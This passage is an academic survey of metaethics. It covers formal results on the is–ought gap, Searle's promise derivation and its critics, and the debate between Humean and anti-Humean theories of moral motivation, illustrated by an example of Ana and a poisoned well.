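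To make this precise, he uses pairs ⟨w, n⟩, where w is a way the world might be and n is a complete standard for what to do. Each sentence corresponds to the set of pairs at which it is true. A sentence is norm-invariant if, whenever it is true at ⟨w, n⟩, it is also true at w paired with any other standard. "There is poison in the well" is norm-invariant, but "Ana ought to warn people" is not. If norm-invariant premises that can all be true together entail a conclusion C, then C is true at every pair where the premises are true. Adding C to the premises therefore excludes no further pairs, so the premises together with C are still norm-invariant.

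Singer illustrates the result with Rachel, who cannot decide whether she ought to give to charity. Some of the pairs she has not ruled out have a standard that calls for giving, and others have a standard that permits her not to. If she accepts the factual premises of a valid argument, all of these pairs satisfy the premises and therefore the conclusion. She can accept the conclusion and remain just as undecided.

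The proof assumes that we evaluate sentences relative to a world and a standard, and that we may combine any world with any standard. Singer calls this assumption minimal, and it is compatible with many theories of what "ought" means. But someone who thinks that the facts determine a single correct standard will regard most of the combinations as impossible. The proof does not refute this view, but as Singer acknowledges, anyone who holds it must either give it up or allow impossible combinations in the theory of meaning.

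Russell treats the is–ought gap as one of several barriers to entailment. We cannot deduce a claim about everything from claims about particular things, or a claim about the future from claims about the past. We also cannot deduce how things must be from how they are, or a claim containing "I" or "here" from claims without such words. She illustrates the last barrier with an example adapted from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods, one angry and one generous, know every truth that can be stated without such words, but neither can deduce from these truths which god he is.

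In each case, she explains that some change could make the conclusion false without making the premises false. For example, adding another villager might make "every villager is healthy" false, but it would not make "Ana is healthy" false. In the logic she uses, something ought to be so if it is so in all the ideal worlds. We can therefore make "Ana ought to warn people" false by changing which possible worlds count as ideal, without altering any fact about the well. Suppose such changes can never make the premises false but can sometimes make the conclusion false. Her theorem is that the premises then do not entail the conclusion, unless no such change could make the conclusion false while the premises are true.

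Russell needs the exception because of an example George Mavrodes published in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "Ana cannot reach the far farm by noon" entails "it is not the case that Ana ought to reach the far farm by noon", so a fact entails something about obligation. On Russell's account, the argument is valid and falls under the exception. If Ana doesn't reach the farm by noon in any possible world, she doesn't do so in any ideal world, whichever worlds are ideal. Prior's tea-drinking argument falls under the exception too.

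The exception covers all and only the valid arguments from facts to an "ought", because leaving the ideal worlds as they are counts as a trivial change. The theorem therefore describes what valid arguments are like, but does not on its own rule out any particular argument. Facts entail an "ought" only if, given those facts, it would be true on any standard. Singer's result also describes the valid arguments without ruling out particular ones. Both results are still useful, because anyone who wants to deduce a controversial duty from facts must first explain why the standards that reject it are impossible.

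### What the gap does not show about morality

People often confuse the logical gap with two stronger claims. Pigden distinguishes the three as kinds of "autonomy of ethics". Logical autonomy is the claim that moral conclusions do not follow by logic alone from non-moral premises, except vacuously. Semantic autonomy is the claim that moral words have no factual synonyms. Ontological autonomy is the claim that moral judgements can be made true only by properties of a special, non-natural kind.

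The argument "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by logic alone, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. It becomes logically valid when we add the definitional truth that no bachelor has a wife. Similarly, someone who believes that "right" *means* "productive of the most happiness" can deduce what is right from facts by adding this definition as a premise. Such a person denies semantic autonomy but can accept logical autonomy. Even if no such definition is correct, moral properties might still be natural ones, just as water is H₂O although "water" does not mean "H₂O". In Pigden's view, ontological autonomy implies the other two, given some plausible assumptions, but neither of them implies ontological autonomy.

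The logical gap does not support non-cognitivism either. The best case Pigden can make for the non-cognitivists is that their theory helps to explain the gap, but the hedgehog example shows that the gap needs no such explanation. Russell's other barriers also suggest that a logical gap does not support non-cognitivism. In his review of Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) remarks that we cannot deduce the future from the past, but nobody concludes from this that predictions only express feelings.

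Many philosophers thought that the gap showed something special about morality, and Pigden blames verificationism, a theory popular in the mid-twentieth century. Verificationists typically held that an ordinary factual statement follows from statements about the evidence for it, so that the right statements about my sensations would entail that there is a hedgehog in front of me. If that were true, ethics would be unusual in having a gap, and the gap would need a special explanation. R. M. Hare explained it by saying that moral judgements are not ordinary statements of fact. Philippa Foot, who accepted a looser verificationism, denied that there was a gap. Without verificationism, there are gaps of this kind everywhere, so the one in ethics is not unusual.

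The is-ought gap doesn't support moral scepticism either, because we know many things that we cannot deduce. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, describe scientists who melt a sample of bismuth and infer the melting point of bismuth in general. This does not follow deductively, but it is good science, because bismuth is an element and its samples are alike. The same inference would be bad for wax, which varies too much. If someone says that the weather is gorgeous, so we ought to go on a picnic, we can treat this as a deduction with an unstated premise about nice weather and picnics, or as a non-deductive inference that needs no further premise. Magnus and Mandle think the choice between these is practical. A sceptic could object that we can check the inference about bismuth by melting more of it, whereas it is unclear how we would check the one about the picnic.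 This is a reasonable worry about moral evidence, but it doesn't depend on the logical gap.

### Jones's promise

The most famous attempt to get an "ought" from facts without Prior's tricks is by Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. It has five lines:

1. Jones said to Smith: "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. In saying this, Jones made a promise to pay Smith $5.
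3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith $5.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith $5.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith $5.

To get from line 1 to line 2, Searle adds the facts that anyone who speaks these words under certain conditions makes a promise, and that those conditions hold. For example, Jones and Smith are conscious and speak English, and Jones is not joking or acting in a play. Line 3 follows because promising is by definition an act of placing oneself under an obligation. To reach line 4, Searle says that people who place themselves under an obligation are, other things being equal, under an obligation. To reach line 5, he says that people ought, other things being equal, to do what they are under an obligation to do. He regards both principles as tautologies, and adds that other things are equal in Jones's case.

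Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, attacked the last two steps. Suppose that Jones has a relative who will be destitute without the money. Then other things are not equal, and he perhaps ought not to pay Smith. Saying that other things *are* equal means that no such consideration outweighs or cancels the promise, which looks like a moral judgement. Searle replies that we need to evaluate only if somebody has an actual reason to offer against paying, and often nobody does. If that fails, he would move the phrase into the conclusion: "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay Smith $5". Pigden rejects the derivation but grants that such a qualified conclusion can still be a substantial moral claim.

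Hare's objection is harder to answer, since the derivation seems to need the moral principle that people ought to keep their promises. Searle says that this principle is as empty as "triangles have three sides". We can ask whether to have the institution of promising at all, but once we call something a promise, we have granted that, other things being equal, its maker ought to keep it.

But some people have understood promises and still denied this. In 1793 the philosopher William Godwin argued that if what I have promised is just, I ought to do it anyway, and if it is unjust, I ought not to do it, "with whatever solemnity" I promised it. Pigden adds a parallel with duelling. Lord Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to introduce "Popery", and Wellington challenged him to a duel. Under the code of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have fought or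 apologised, but we can know this and still think that duelling is barbaric and that the challenge put him under no moral obligation. Similarly, it follows from Jones's words only that he ought to pay according to the rules of promising. To conclude that he really ought to pay, we need the moral premise that people ought to follow those rules.

Searle later replied that people have only the obligations they have accepted in some way, as Jones had and Winchelsea had not. But people have always believed in obligations that nobody agreed to. Orestes had a duty to avenge his father and a duty to spare his father's killer, who was his mother, though he had consented to neither. Ana's duty to warn the village, if she has one, does not depend on her consent either.

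Searle also considered an anthropologist who reads each line as a report, so that line 2 becomes "he did what they call promising" and line 5 becomes "according to them he ought to pay". Searle answered that we can read the lines this way but don't have to, and that the derivation is still valid if we take them literally. This is true only if the literal reading doesn't already commit us to the rules, and the example of the duel suggests that it does. So Searle probably does not reach an unqualified "ought". Even if he does, he relies on what "promise" means, so he refutes semantic autonomy but not logical autonomy.

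### If the proof succeeds, will Jones pay?

Even if every step is correct, none of the premises is about Jones's desires, and nothing follows about what he will feel or do. Searle emphasises that Jones ought to pay (line 5) whatever he wants and whether or not paying would get him anything. The derivation is about Jones in the third person, so he may never hear of it. He could also check every line, find no mistake, and still not pay.

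A judgement internalist holds that Jones cannot sincerely accept line 5 of Searle's proof without feeling some pull towards paying. But the internalist holds this about anyone who sincerely judges "I ought to pay", however they came to that judgement. If Jones does feel a pull, the explanation is the nature of such judgements or what Jones is like.

Suppose instead that the derivation fails and no obligation ever follows from facts. Jones may still reach for his wallet as soon as he remembers what he said to Smith. We could not tell from the failed derivation whether the memory motivates him by itself or only because he wants to keep his word.

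One can connect the two questions by definition. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu interprets Hume as counting a judgement as moral only if it is intrinsically motivating. On this view, a sociopath who says "murdering is wrong" in the tone of "the floor is creaky" makes no moral judgement. If Jones derives line 5 and is unmoved, he has not made one either. But this definition only changes what we call his state of mind, and doesn't make him any more likely to pay.

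The proofs on the other side are also neutral about motivation. In the version of Singer's proof that uses Gibbard's theory of meaning, the standard in each pair is a complete plan for action, which suggests that someone who accepts a standard is already set to follow it. But Singer notes that the proof works equally well with any other normative standard. The logic is the same whether Ana has adopted the standard as her own plan or merely knows what it requires, as we know the rules of duelling.

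## The view that belief never motivates without desire

Humeans about motivation have a simple explanation of how Jones could check every line of Searle's proof and still not pay. The proof gives him only a belief, and they hold that no belief, whatever it is about, moves anyone to act unless it combines with a desire. The theory takes its name from Hume's "Of the influencing motives of the will" (*Treatise* 2.3.3), where he attacked the commonplace that virtuous people follow reason when it conflicts with passion. He set out to prove that reason alone never moves the will and can never oppose a passion.

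### Hume's three arguments

On Hume's account, reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. Arithmetic alone doesn't motivate anyone. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Reasoning about causes comes closer to motivating us, but Hume thinks the motive still comes from feeling. When we expect pain or pleasure from something, we feel averse to it or drawn to it, and this feeling spreads to whatever we believe to be its cause. Ana dreads her neighbours falling ill, works out that water from the well would make them ill, and so comes to dread their drinking it. If she were indifferent to both the illness and the water, she would not care that the water causes the illness.

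The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hume's argument that reason alone never moves us largely empirical. Its weakness is that Hume considers beliefs about sums and causes but not beliefs such as "I ought to warn them", which his opponents think do move people. He cannot reply that reason never produces such beliefs, because his argument for that in Book 3 already assumes that reason alone never moves us. Sandis (2009), in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, repeats a parody by Frank Snare: no fish interest me, trout do interest me, so trout are not fish. The argument is valid, but someone interested in trout should have considered them before accepting the first premise.

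Hume next argues that reason cannot hold a passion back. Suppose Ana longs to stay by the fire. Only a contrary impulse could stop her, and anything that can supply such an impulse could also move her by itself. Since reason cannot move her, it cannot restrain her either. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". This argument is only as strong as the one before it, but Hume adds a good explanation of why reason and passion seem to conflict. Some desires, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that we notice them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. Hume takes strength of mind to consist in calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

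Hume's remaining argument is that passions cannot contradict reason because they do not represent anything. To be contrary to reason is to be a bad copy of something else, as a false belief is. A passion, Hume says, is not a copy of anything. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. We call a passion unreasonable only when it comes with a mistaken belief, either about what exists or about how to get what we want. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, illustrates this with Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin and tonic, when it is gin and petrol. The fault is in his belief, and the desire will go once he learns the truth. If no such mistake is involved, Hume thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched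 finger.

Few Humeans today would defend this argument as it stands. Ana's anger is *about* the poisoner, unlike her height, which is not about anything. There also seem to be irrational desires that involve no false belief. Suppose a man wants to buy a Picasso and correctly believes that the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy that painting. Smith agrees with Hume's critics that this man is irrational although his beliefs are not at fault. (Lacking such a desire is not always irrational. Smith remarks that he wants money and could get it by killing his wife for the insurance, but he is surely not irrational for having no desire to do so.) So a Humean about motivation can give up Hume's claim that we can criticise desires only for the beliefs behind them.

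### Beliefs about pain to come

Hume himself provides evidence against the theory. In an earlier section of the *Treatise*, on the influence of belief (1.3.10), he writes that when we believe a pleasure or pain is coming, the idea of it affects our passions much as the feeling itself would, though less strongly. If so, Ana's belief that the water will hurt her could be enough to make her averse to it. Hume also held that anything may turn out to cause anything, so he can hardly rule this out in advance.

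One reply is that an aversion still comes between the belief and the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume does not appear to allow that any other state can cause an intentional action without first producing a passion, though he never argues for this restriction. On this reply, desire is always present, but a belief can create it.

A bolder reply is that Ana had the relevant desire all along. Hume's list of calm desires includes a general "aversion to evil, consider'd merely as such", and by "evil" he means pain among other things. Perhaps the belief about the water only gives this standing aversion a new object. But it is unclear whether "standing aversion" names a separate desire or only the fact that people become averse to whatever they believe will hurt them. If it names only that fact, the belief produces the new aversion without help from an earlier desire.

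Sandis offers a third solution, denying that Hume held the modern Humean theory. He argues that when Hume calls reason inert, he means only that beliefs that come from reason alone cannot move us. On this reading, moral beliefs can move us because they come partly from feeling. This makes Hume more consistent, and it fits the section of Book 3 in which he says that morals influence action. It would also mean that defenders of the modern theory cannot rely on Hume's authority and need their own arguments.

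### Smith's argument from goals

Smith published the most influential of these in 1987. It is an argument about what it is to act for a purpose, and needs none of Hume's claims about pleasure, pain or copies. In outline:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. No belief is a state of that kind, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world.
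4. The states that the world is supposed to fit are desires.
5. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

Line 1 restricts the argument to things that people do on purpose. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of someone standing on another person's foot. The motivating reason for staying there is a desire to hurt the other person, together with a belief that standing there hurts them. Drunkenness may explain why this seemed the best way to hurt them, but it is not a motivating reason, since being drunk does not involve aiming at anything. Blinks and stumbles have causes but no goals, so they are not counterexamples to the theory.

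Lines 2 and 3 apply the direction-of-fit contrast to goals. If Ana's goal is that everyone hears about the poison by noon, and at eleven half the village has not heard, she runs faster rather than concluding that her goal was mistaken.

An opponent will probably attack line 3. The judgement "I ought to warn them" might have to fit the evidence about what Ana ought to do and also give her the goal of warning them. It would then have to fit the world in one respect, and the world would have to fit it in another, so it would not be contradictory. Humeans reply that if Ana could keep the judgement and lose the goal, she must have had two states from the start, one of them a desire. That is a good reply if she could always lose one without the other, but judgement internalists deny that she could.

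### What "supposed to fit" means

The argument depends on what "supposed to" means. It might mean that a false belief ought to be given up, whereas an unfulfilled desire need not be. That is plausible, but it does not show that beliefs cannot also motivate people, because a standard that beliefs ought to meet does not limit what else they can do.

Smith therefore distinguished belief from desire by how each tends to respond when a person perceives that something is not so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire for it tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about. For example, if Ana believes that the lid is on the well and then sees that it is off, she will tend to lose that belief, but if she wants the lid to be on, she will tend to keep wanting this and be disposed to fetch it.

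Critics including David Sobel and David Copp have asked what "perceives" means here. If perceiving that the lid is off includes believing that it is, the definition is circular, because it explains belief in terms of belief. If perceiving is only a matter of how things look, the definition is false, because a straight stick looks bent when it is half under water, but we still believe it is straight.

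Sobel and Copp also gave counterexamples to Smith's definition in 2001. A religious believer may keep believing in a perfectly good and all-powerful God while conceding that the evil in the world is incompatible with such a God. By Smith's definition, this belief looks like a desire. A basketball fan may passionately want a team to win but drop the desire as soon as the team starts to lose, so by the same definition the desire looks like a belief.

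A Humean can answer that these are only tendencies, which other things can interfere with. The believer's faith protects a belief that would otherwise be lost, and the fan may give up the desire in order to avoid disappointment. To deal with the circularity, we might define belief, desire and perception together by how they affect one another, much as we explain "buyer" and "seller" together. These answers are reasonable, but they make the definition much less informative, since almost any stubborn belief or fickle desire can count as a case of interference.

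*Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) raises similar problems for Smith's definition and for a rival one by Lloyd Humberstone, and concludes that we should understand direction of fit in normative terms after all. But the example of the clock then applies again, because a normative definition separates beliefs from desires without showing what beliefs can cause. A definition in terms of tendencies does connect desire with action, but we would then have to find out whether moral beliefs have the same tendency, and no definition can settle that. *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) attacks the whole strategy by disputing the assumption that desires are necessary for motivation because they have some special feature, such as a direction of fit, that beliefs lack.

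Smith's definition also invites the charge that the theory is trivial, which is only partly fair. Because "desire" might seem too narrow a word for everything that moves people, he allowed Humeans to use "pro-attitude" instead, meaning any state that the world must fit. So if Ana's sense of duty gave her a goal, it would count as a pro-attitude, and it seems that nothing could refute the theory. Goals do involve pro-attitudes by definition, but the claim that a pro-attitude is never also a belief is substantial, and it is the one Smith's opponents reject.

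### Other marks of desire

Another way to answer the charge is to identify what desires do besides move us, then check whether people acting from duty show these other signs. Sinhababu (2009) takes this approach in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. On his account, desires move us more strongly the stronger they are and the likelier an action is to satisfy them. They give us pleasure when what we want becomes more probable, and displeasure when it becomes less so. They draw our attention to things connected with their objects, as when a hungry person entering a kitchen notices the pie and not the hum of the refrigerator. Vivid images of what we want make them more powerful. Desires also come in two "flavours": positive desires, which bring delight or disappointment, and aversions, which bring relief or anxiety.

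Sinhababu applies this to a teacher who has promised to return a pile of papers tomorrow and whose friends invite him to a party. The teacher stays in and says, "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do." Searle and others think that such cases show a motive different in kind from desire. Sinhababu agrees that the motive feels different, and explains this by the teacher's having a positive desire for the party and an aversion to breaking his promise. The thought of missing the party disappoints him, but the thought of facing his students empty-handed makes him anxious. Another teacher might never consider going, and feel only a calm necessity about the grading. This teacher knows that he keeps his promises, so he does not vividly imagine breaking one, and his aversion stays calm even though it determines what he does.

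Sinhababu argues that explaining all this by the teacher's belief that he ought to grade would make for a more complicated theory. When somebody surrounded by bees gets up and moves away, the obvious explanation is an aversion to being stung, and no moral belief is involved. Everyone therefore needs aversions in their account of the mind. The Humean uses them to explain the teacher's case too, while the opponent has to add a new kind of motive.

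The theory also neatly explains weakness of will. Sinhababu describes watching television at two in the morning, when he knows he should go to bed to avoid missing a workshop on formal epistemology. He keeps telling himself to go to sleep, but watches for another hour. The programme is in front of him, while the workshop is an abstract prospect. Vivid images greatly increase the feeling and motivational force of a desire, but do less to increase its control over attention. So his desire to learn something can still direct his attention when he judges what he should do, while his desire to keep watching determines what he does.

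The philosopher Stephen Darwall offers a harder case. Roberta grows up in comfort, only vaguely aware that other people suffer. At university she sees a film about textile workers with lung disease and low wages, is shocked, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, and that we don't need an earlier desire to explain her decision. Sinhababu takes her shock as evidence that she already wanted others not to suffer, since people with that desire feel dismay when they discover more suffering than they expected. On his account, the desire had lain dormant because nothing in her sheltered life activated it, just as he strongly wants his mother to be safe but doesn't think about it on most days.

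Sinhababu then imagines Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and is something of a sadist. Pinkerton sees the same film, understands it just as well, and asks about summer work as one of the company's anti-union thugs. The comparison makes it hard to believe that a vivid grasp of the facts was enough to move Roberta. But it doesn't show that Pinkerton is missing a desire. An opponent could say he is missing the belief that the workers' suffering is a reason to help them, and Sinhababu allows some of his opponents to redescribe the case in their own terms.

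Sinhababu's case therefore rests on simplicity. Everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust are desires, and he knows of no equally uncontroversial example of a belief that moves people by itself. This is a good reason to prefer the Humean explanation where both sides explain the facts equally well, but it is not a proof, and a single clear case of belief moving someone without desire would outweigh it. Sinhababu would accept this. He claims only that the theory is true of human beings, not of every possible agent, and says that we should reject it if we did not have the feelings it predicts. This also answers the charge that the theory is trivial. If people regularly kept their promises without anxiety at the thought of breaking them, relief at being released from them or any pull on their attention, it would be much harder to say that they had acted on an aversion to breaking them.

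### What Humeans can accept

*Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith published the same year as his paper, objects that he does not bring out the central issue between the two sides. One candidate is where the desire comes from. Thomas Nagel agreed that a desire underlies every intentional act, but thought that some of these desires do not require an earlier desire. If he is right, Ana need not have cared about her neighbours before she judged that she ought to warn them.

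Smith's version of the theory allows this, and excludes only the case in which Ana runs with no desire at all. He still refuses to say that the judgement *motivates* her new desire, since we call even a belief motivated only when people hold it because they want it to be true, as in wishful thinking. This is a fair point about the word "motive", but his argument gives us no reason to deny that Ana's moral belief could lead her to run to the neighbours even if she had no earlier concern for them or for doing what she ought.

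Sinhababu does exclude it, at least where the desire is supposed to come from reasoning. He adds a second principle, that reasoning can change our desires only if it starts from a desire we already have. Without this principle, he says, reason looks more like the master of the passions than their slave. The strong form of the motivation reading, on which no belief is enough unless the person already cares about something, needs this principle or something like it. The evidence for the principle is his treatment of cases such as Roberta's, since Smith's argument about goals does not support it.

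Neither version implies anything about what people ought to do. Sinhababu says that his account is neutral about what our genuine obligations are. Smith goes further, arguing that a Humean about motivation can consistently hold that reason itself requires everyone to have certain desires, even people who lack them. So a Humean can say that the workers' suffering is an excellent reason for Pinkerton to join the boycott, that he ought to join it, and even that he is irrational for not wanting to. The Humean would add only that none of this will motivate him unless he comes to want something that the boycott would serve.

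## The view that some beliefs motivate by themselves

Opponents of the Humean theory think that Pinkerton, who saw the film and felt nothing for the workers, may only be missing a belief. If he came to believe that their suffering was a reason to help them, this could move him even if he had never wanted anything of the kind before. But they disagree about how. Some say that the belief would produce a new desire, which would then move him. Others say that a proper view of the situation would be enough to explain his action, and that mentioning a desire would add nothing. Still others say that the belief and the desire would be a single state. An objection to one of these views may not apply to the others.

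### Desires that we reason our way into

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we reach by thinking. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, illustrates the second kind with someone who wants to take the law school entrance test because she wants to go to law school and believes the test is required. That explains why she takes the test, and saying that she also wants to take it adds nothing. Humeans think that every chain of motivated desires can be traced back to an unmotivated one, but Nagel thinks that we sometimes find only the recognition of a reason.

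Nagel's main example is prudence. Suppose you are going to Italy next summer and will want to speak Italian there, but the language doesn't interest you today. Nagel thinks the trip already gives you a reason to start learning, and that you can see this without any present desire to please your future self. You only have to recognise that the person who will want to speak Italian is you, and that the present is just one time among others. Your concern for your future self is then a result of this judgement and not its source. Nagel argues similarly about altruism. If Ana recognises that she is one person among others, her neighbours' interest in staying alive can directly give her a reason to act.

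On Nagel's view, ordinary facts about what people need can motivate someone who recognises them as reasons. But he did not think every belief could motivate in this way. He imagined someone who wants to put parsley on the moon simply because he believes there is none there, and thought a good theory of motivation should not make such a desire look intelligible.

A Humean will object that anyone who studies Italian for the sake of her holiday must want the holiday to go well. Nagel agrees, but says that this follows trivially from her acting for the sake of the holiday. He infers that the desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of her being motivated, and need not have caused anything. In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden complains that Philippa Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy all relied on this bad argument. If John is a son, it follows that he has had parents, but this does not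 show that they played no part in producing him.

Pigden's reply assumes that a desire, like a parent, is by definition a kind of cause. To test whether people think of desires this way, he surveyed 139 first-year students in England and New Zealand. In one question, Alice flips a switch because she believes this will turn on the light. Of the New Zealanders, 89 per cent said that a desire for light caused her to flip it, as did 72 per cent of the English students. A question closer to the dispute with Nagel concerned a traffic officer who refuses a bribe. Clear majorities, 71 and 66 per cent, agreed that her desire to do her duty caused the refusal because it was stronger than her desire for the money. The lower figures are hard to interpret because the question also asked about a colleague who took the bribe. The survey measured only how the students conceive of desire, and they could share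 a concept that misdescribes their minds.

Pigden's criticism of the argument is sound, but Nagel's position does not depend on that argument. Piper points out that even if motivated desires are real events with real effects, the thinking that produced them had effects too. Nagel needs only to claim that no earlier desire lay behind the thinking. But he has not proved this, and Piper notices that he also describes our acceptance of the principles of practical reason as embodied in certain general desires, which a Humean would readily accept.

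### How the virtuous person sees things

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that virtue is a kind of perception. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. We could explain this by her concern for her friends and her knowledge that this one needs comfort. McDowell grants, for the sake of argument, that this knowledge would not move her without the concern. But the same explanation would fit a person who comforts a friend while thinking that she really ought to be doing something else. The virtuous person is distinctive in seeing her friend's trouble as *the* important fact about the evening. In McDowell's term, this fact "silences" the party's pleasures, which means that she gives them no weight at all as a reason to go. He holds that nobody could see the situation this way and fail to act, so the way she sees it is enough to explain what she does.

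A Humean might object that someone else could see exactly what she sees and go to the party anyway. McDowell follows Aristotle in answering that this person has at best a blurred view of the situation, because a desire to do otherwise has clouded it. A Humean might also try to divide what the virtuous person sees into knowledge of a plain fact and a desire. McDowell asks which desire this would be. Her concern for her friends does not explain why their troubles matter more to her tonight than anything else. Her wish to live as one should is a better candidate, and he agrees that she has something like it. But he thinks nobody could write down exactly what this is a wish for, because following any set of rules for living will sooner or later lead to an answer that seems wrong even to the person who wrote them. We can understand what she wants only by learning to see particular situations as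 she does, so we cannot identify the desire first and then add it to the bare facts.

This is a good argument against the idea that virtuous people all have a simple appetite for virtue, like hunger, but it is less clear that it refutes the Humean theory. Perhaps we cannot say what someone's taste in music is without mentioning particular pieces that she likes, but a person with perfect hearing could still lack the taste. *Virtuous Construal* notes that McDowell uses "knowledge" in an uncommon way, for an outlook with both evaluative and affective aspects. The Humean can say that the affective part is what moves the virtuous person. McDowell thinks that only a prejudice in favour of science makes us suppose that genuine knowledge cannot affect the will. But he admits that he has not properly answered a more careful opponent, who grants that we cannot divide the virtuous person's perception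 in two but denies that it shows her how things are in an independent reality.

If Ana is virtuous in McDowell's sense, she need only think that warning the village is the thing to do, without needing the word "ought". The news about the well "silences" competing considerations, in McDowell's term, so neither her breakfast nor the cold weather seems to her a reason to stay in. A neighbour who knows the same fact but sees it as only one piece of news among several may not be moved by it at all.

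### States that are both belief and desire

Some philosophers think that Ana's moral judgement is both a belief and a desire. They call such a state a "besire", a word usually credited to J. E. J. Altham. Smith claims that no state can have both directions of fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Little replies that one state can have both if each direction concerns a different proposition.

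A more promising objection is that a person can lose the desire and keep the belief. Park argues in *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* that this can happen when the person's bodily condition changes, so the belief and the desire must have been two states all along. Suppose Ana comes down with a fever and no longer feels any urge to go out, though she would still say that she ought to. A defender of besires could reply that she has lost the besire and now has an ordinary belief with the same content. This is possible, but it is hard to test if the only evidence for the change is that she no longer wants to go.

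In *Appetitive besires and the fuss about fit*, Swartzer defends besires without relying on claims about moral judgement. He examines the hypothesis that appetites are a form of perceptual experience. If hunger is partly a way of perceiving something, states that both represent and motivate are common, and we can hardly reject besires as bizarre. But it would not follow that Ana's moral judgement is a besire. People who believe in besires usually have moral beliefs in mind, and do not claim that the bare belief "there is poison in the well" is a besire.

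### The governor's reason

May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, does not appeal to besires. He accepts that Ana warns her neighbours only if she wants to, and that beliefs and desires are different states. He claims only that her belief that warning them is right can produce this desire without serving any desire she already had. In his terms, an ultimate desire is one we do not have merely as a means to something else. Humeans hold that all ultimate desires are unmotivated, but May holds that some are motivated.

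As governor of Florida, Charlie Crist proposed to pardon the singer Jim Morrison for allegedly lewd behaviour at a concert in 1969. He said he was doing it "for the pure and simple reason" that he thought it was the right thing to do. May accepts this explanation. He contrasts Crist with a man, adapted from an example by Warren Quinn, who turns on any radio that he believes is off, though he sees nothing good about having it on and doesn't mind silence. The man's belief that a radio is off may cause his desire to turn it on, but it doesn't help us understand why doing so seemed worthwhile to him, whereas Crist's belief that the pardon was right does help us understand why it seemed worthwhile to Crist. So May's argument applies to beliefs about what is right, best or worthwhile, not to ordinary factual beliefs.

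May thinks that explanations like Crist's put the burden of proof on Humeans. He searched the internet and found over 35 million results for phrases such as "because I knew it was the right thing to do", but only 4.5 million for phrases such as "because he wanted to do the right thing". He thinks we should take people literally unless we have good reason not to, just as we believe that some people care about others until someone proves that everyone is selfish.

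These numbers are weak evidence, since people leave out what they think is obvious. We often explain what someone did without mentioning her beliefs, and we may leave out her wish to do right for the same reason. May replies that Humeans need a reason to think people have left something out. That is fair, but people who say they acted because it was right are seldom trying to say whether an earlier desire played a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people's reports of their own motives are notoriously unreliable. So everyday speech may slightly support May's view, but probably not enough to put a heavy burden of proof on the Humean.

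### Which train to catch

Michael Huemer, a defender of objective moral truth, explains the Humean theory's plausibility differently. In his blog post *Moral Motivation*, he imagines someone at a station who believes that the train for the airport is about to leave. This belief favours neither boarding nor staying, because she may want to reach the airport or to avoid it. But if she believes that going to the airport is *good*, that belief already favours boarding. Huemer thinks that Humeans look at beliefs of the first kind and hastily generalise to all beliefs.

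The example shows that the two beliefs differ, but not that the second would motivate anyone to board the train. A "board now" instruction on the platform would also favour one course of action, but a traveller could understand it and ignore it. Huemer needs the further claim that accepting an evaluative belief, unlike reading an instruction, tends to motivate people.

He supports this claim by distinguishing four kinds of motive: appetites, emotions, prudence, and impartial reasons, which include judgements about what is right. In his view, the ordinary word "desire" covers only the first two. If Humeans stretch it to cover all four, their theory becomes trivially true. Otherwise it is false, since people sometimes don't do what they want because they judge it unwise or unjust. Humeans can avoid this dilemma by using Sinhababu's further marks of desire, provided that people who act on a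 sense of duty also show those marks.

Huemer also argues that Humeans cannot explain what is *weak* about giving in to temptation if everyone acts on their strongest desire. He thinks that judgements and desires are different in kind, so there is no common scale on which one could be stronger than the other. But without a common scale, it is hard to see why more people give in to large temptations than to small ones, as they seem to. A Humean who accepts Sinhababu's account of vivid images can explain this easily.

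### "There is poison in the well" and "I ought to warn them"

None of these philosophers holds that knowing the well is poisoned would move everyone to act. May and Huemer think Ana needs an evaluative belief, such as "I ought to warn them" or "it would be good if they lived". Nagel and McDowell think she can act on the news itself, but only if she recognises it as a reason or sees it as the fact that matters. Someone could know everything a chemist could tell them about the water without doing either.

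So the motivation reading may be right about ordinary facts even if the Humean theory is false. If May is right, Ana must get from "there is poison in the well" to "I ought to warn them" before she is motivated to act, and she cannot deduce the second from the first by logic alone. She may have learned as a child that one warns people of danger, or it may strike her as obvious. May's theory is about what happens once she believes she ought to warn them, and that belief will have the same effect on her whether or not it is true. To conclude that a *fact* motivates her, we would also have to think, as Huemer does, that there are facts about what is good or right and that she is aware of one.

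### A standing wish to do what is right

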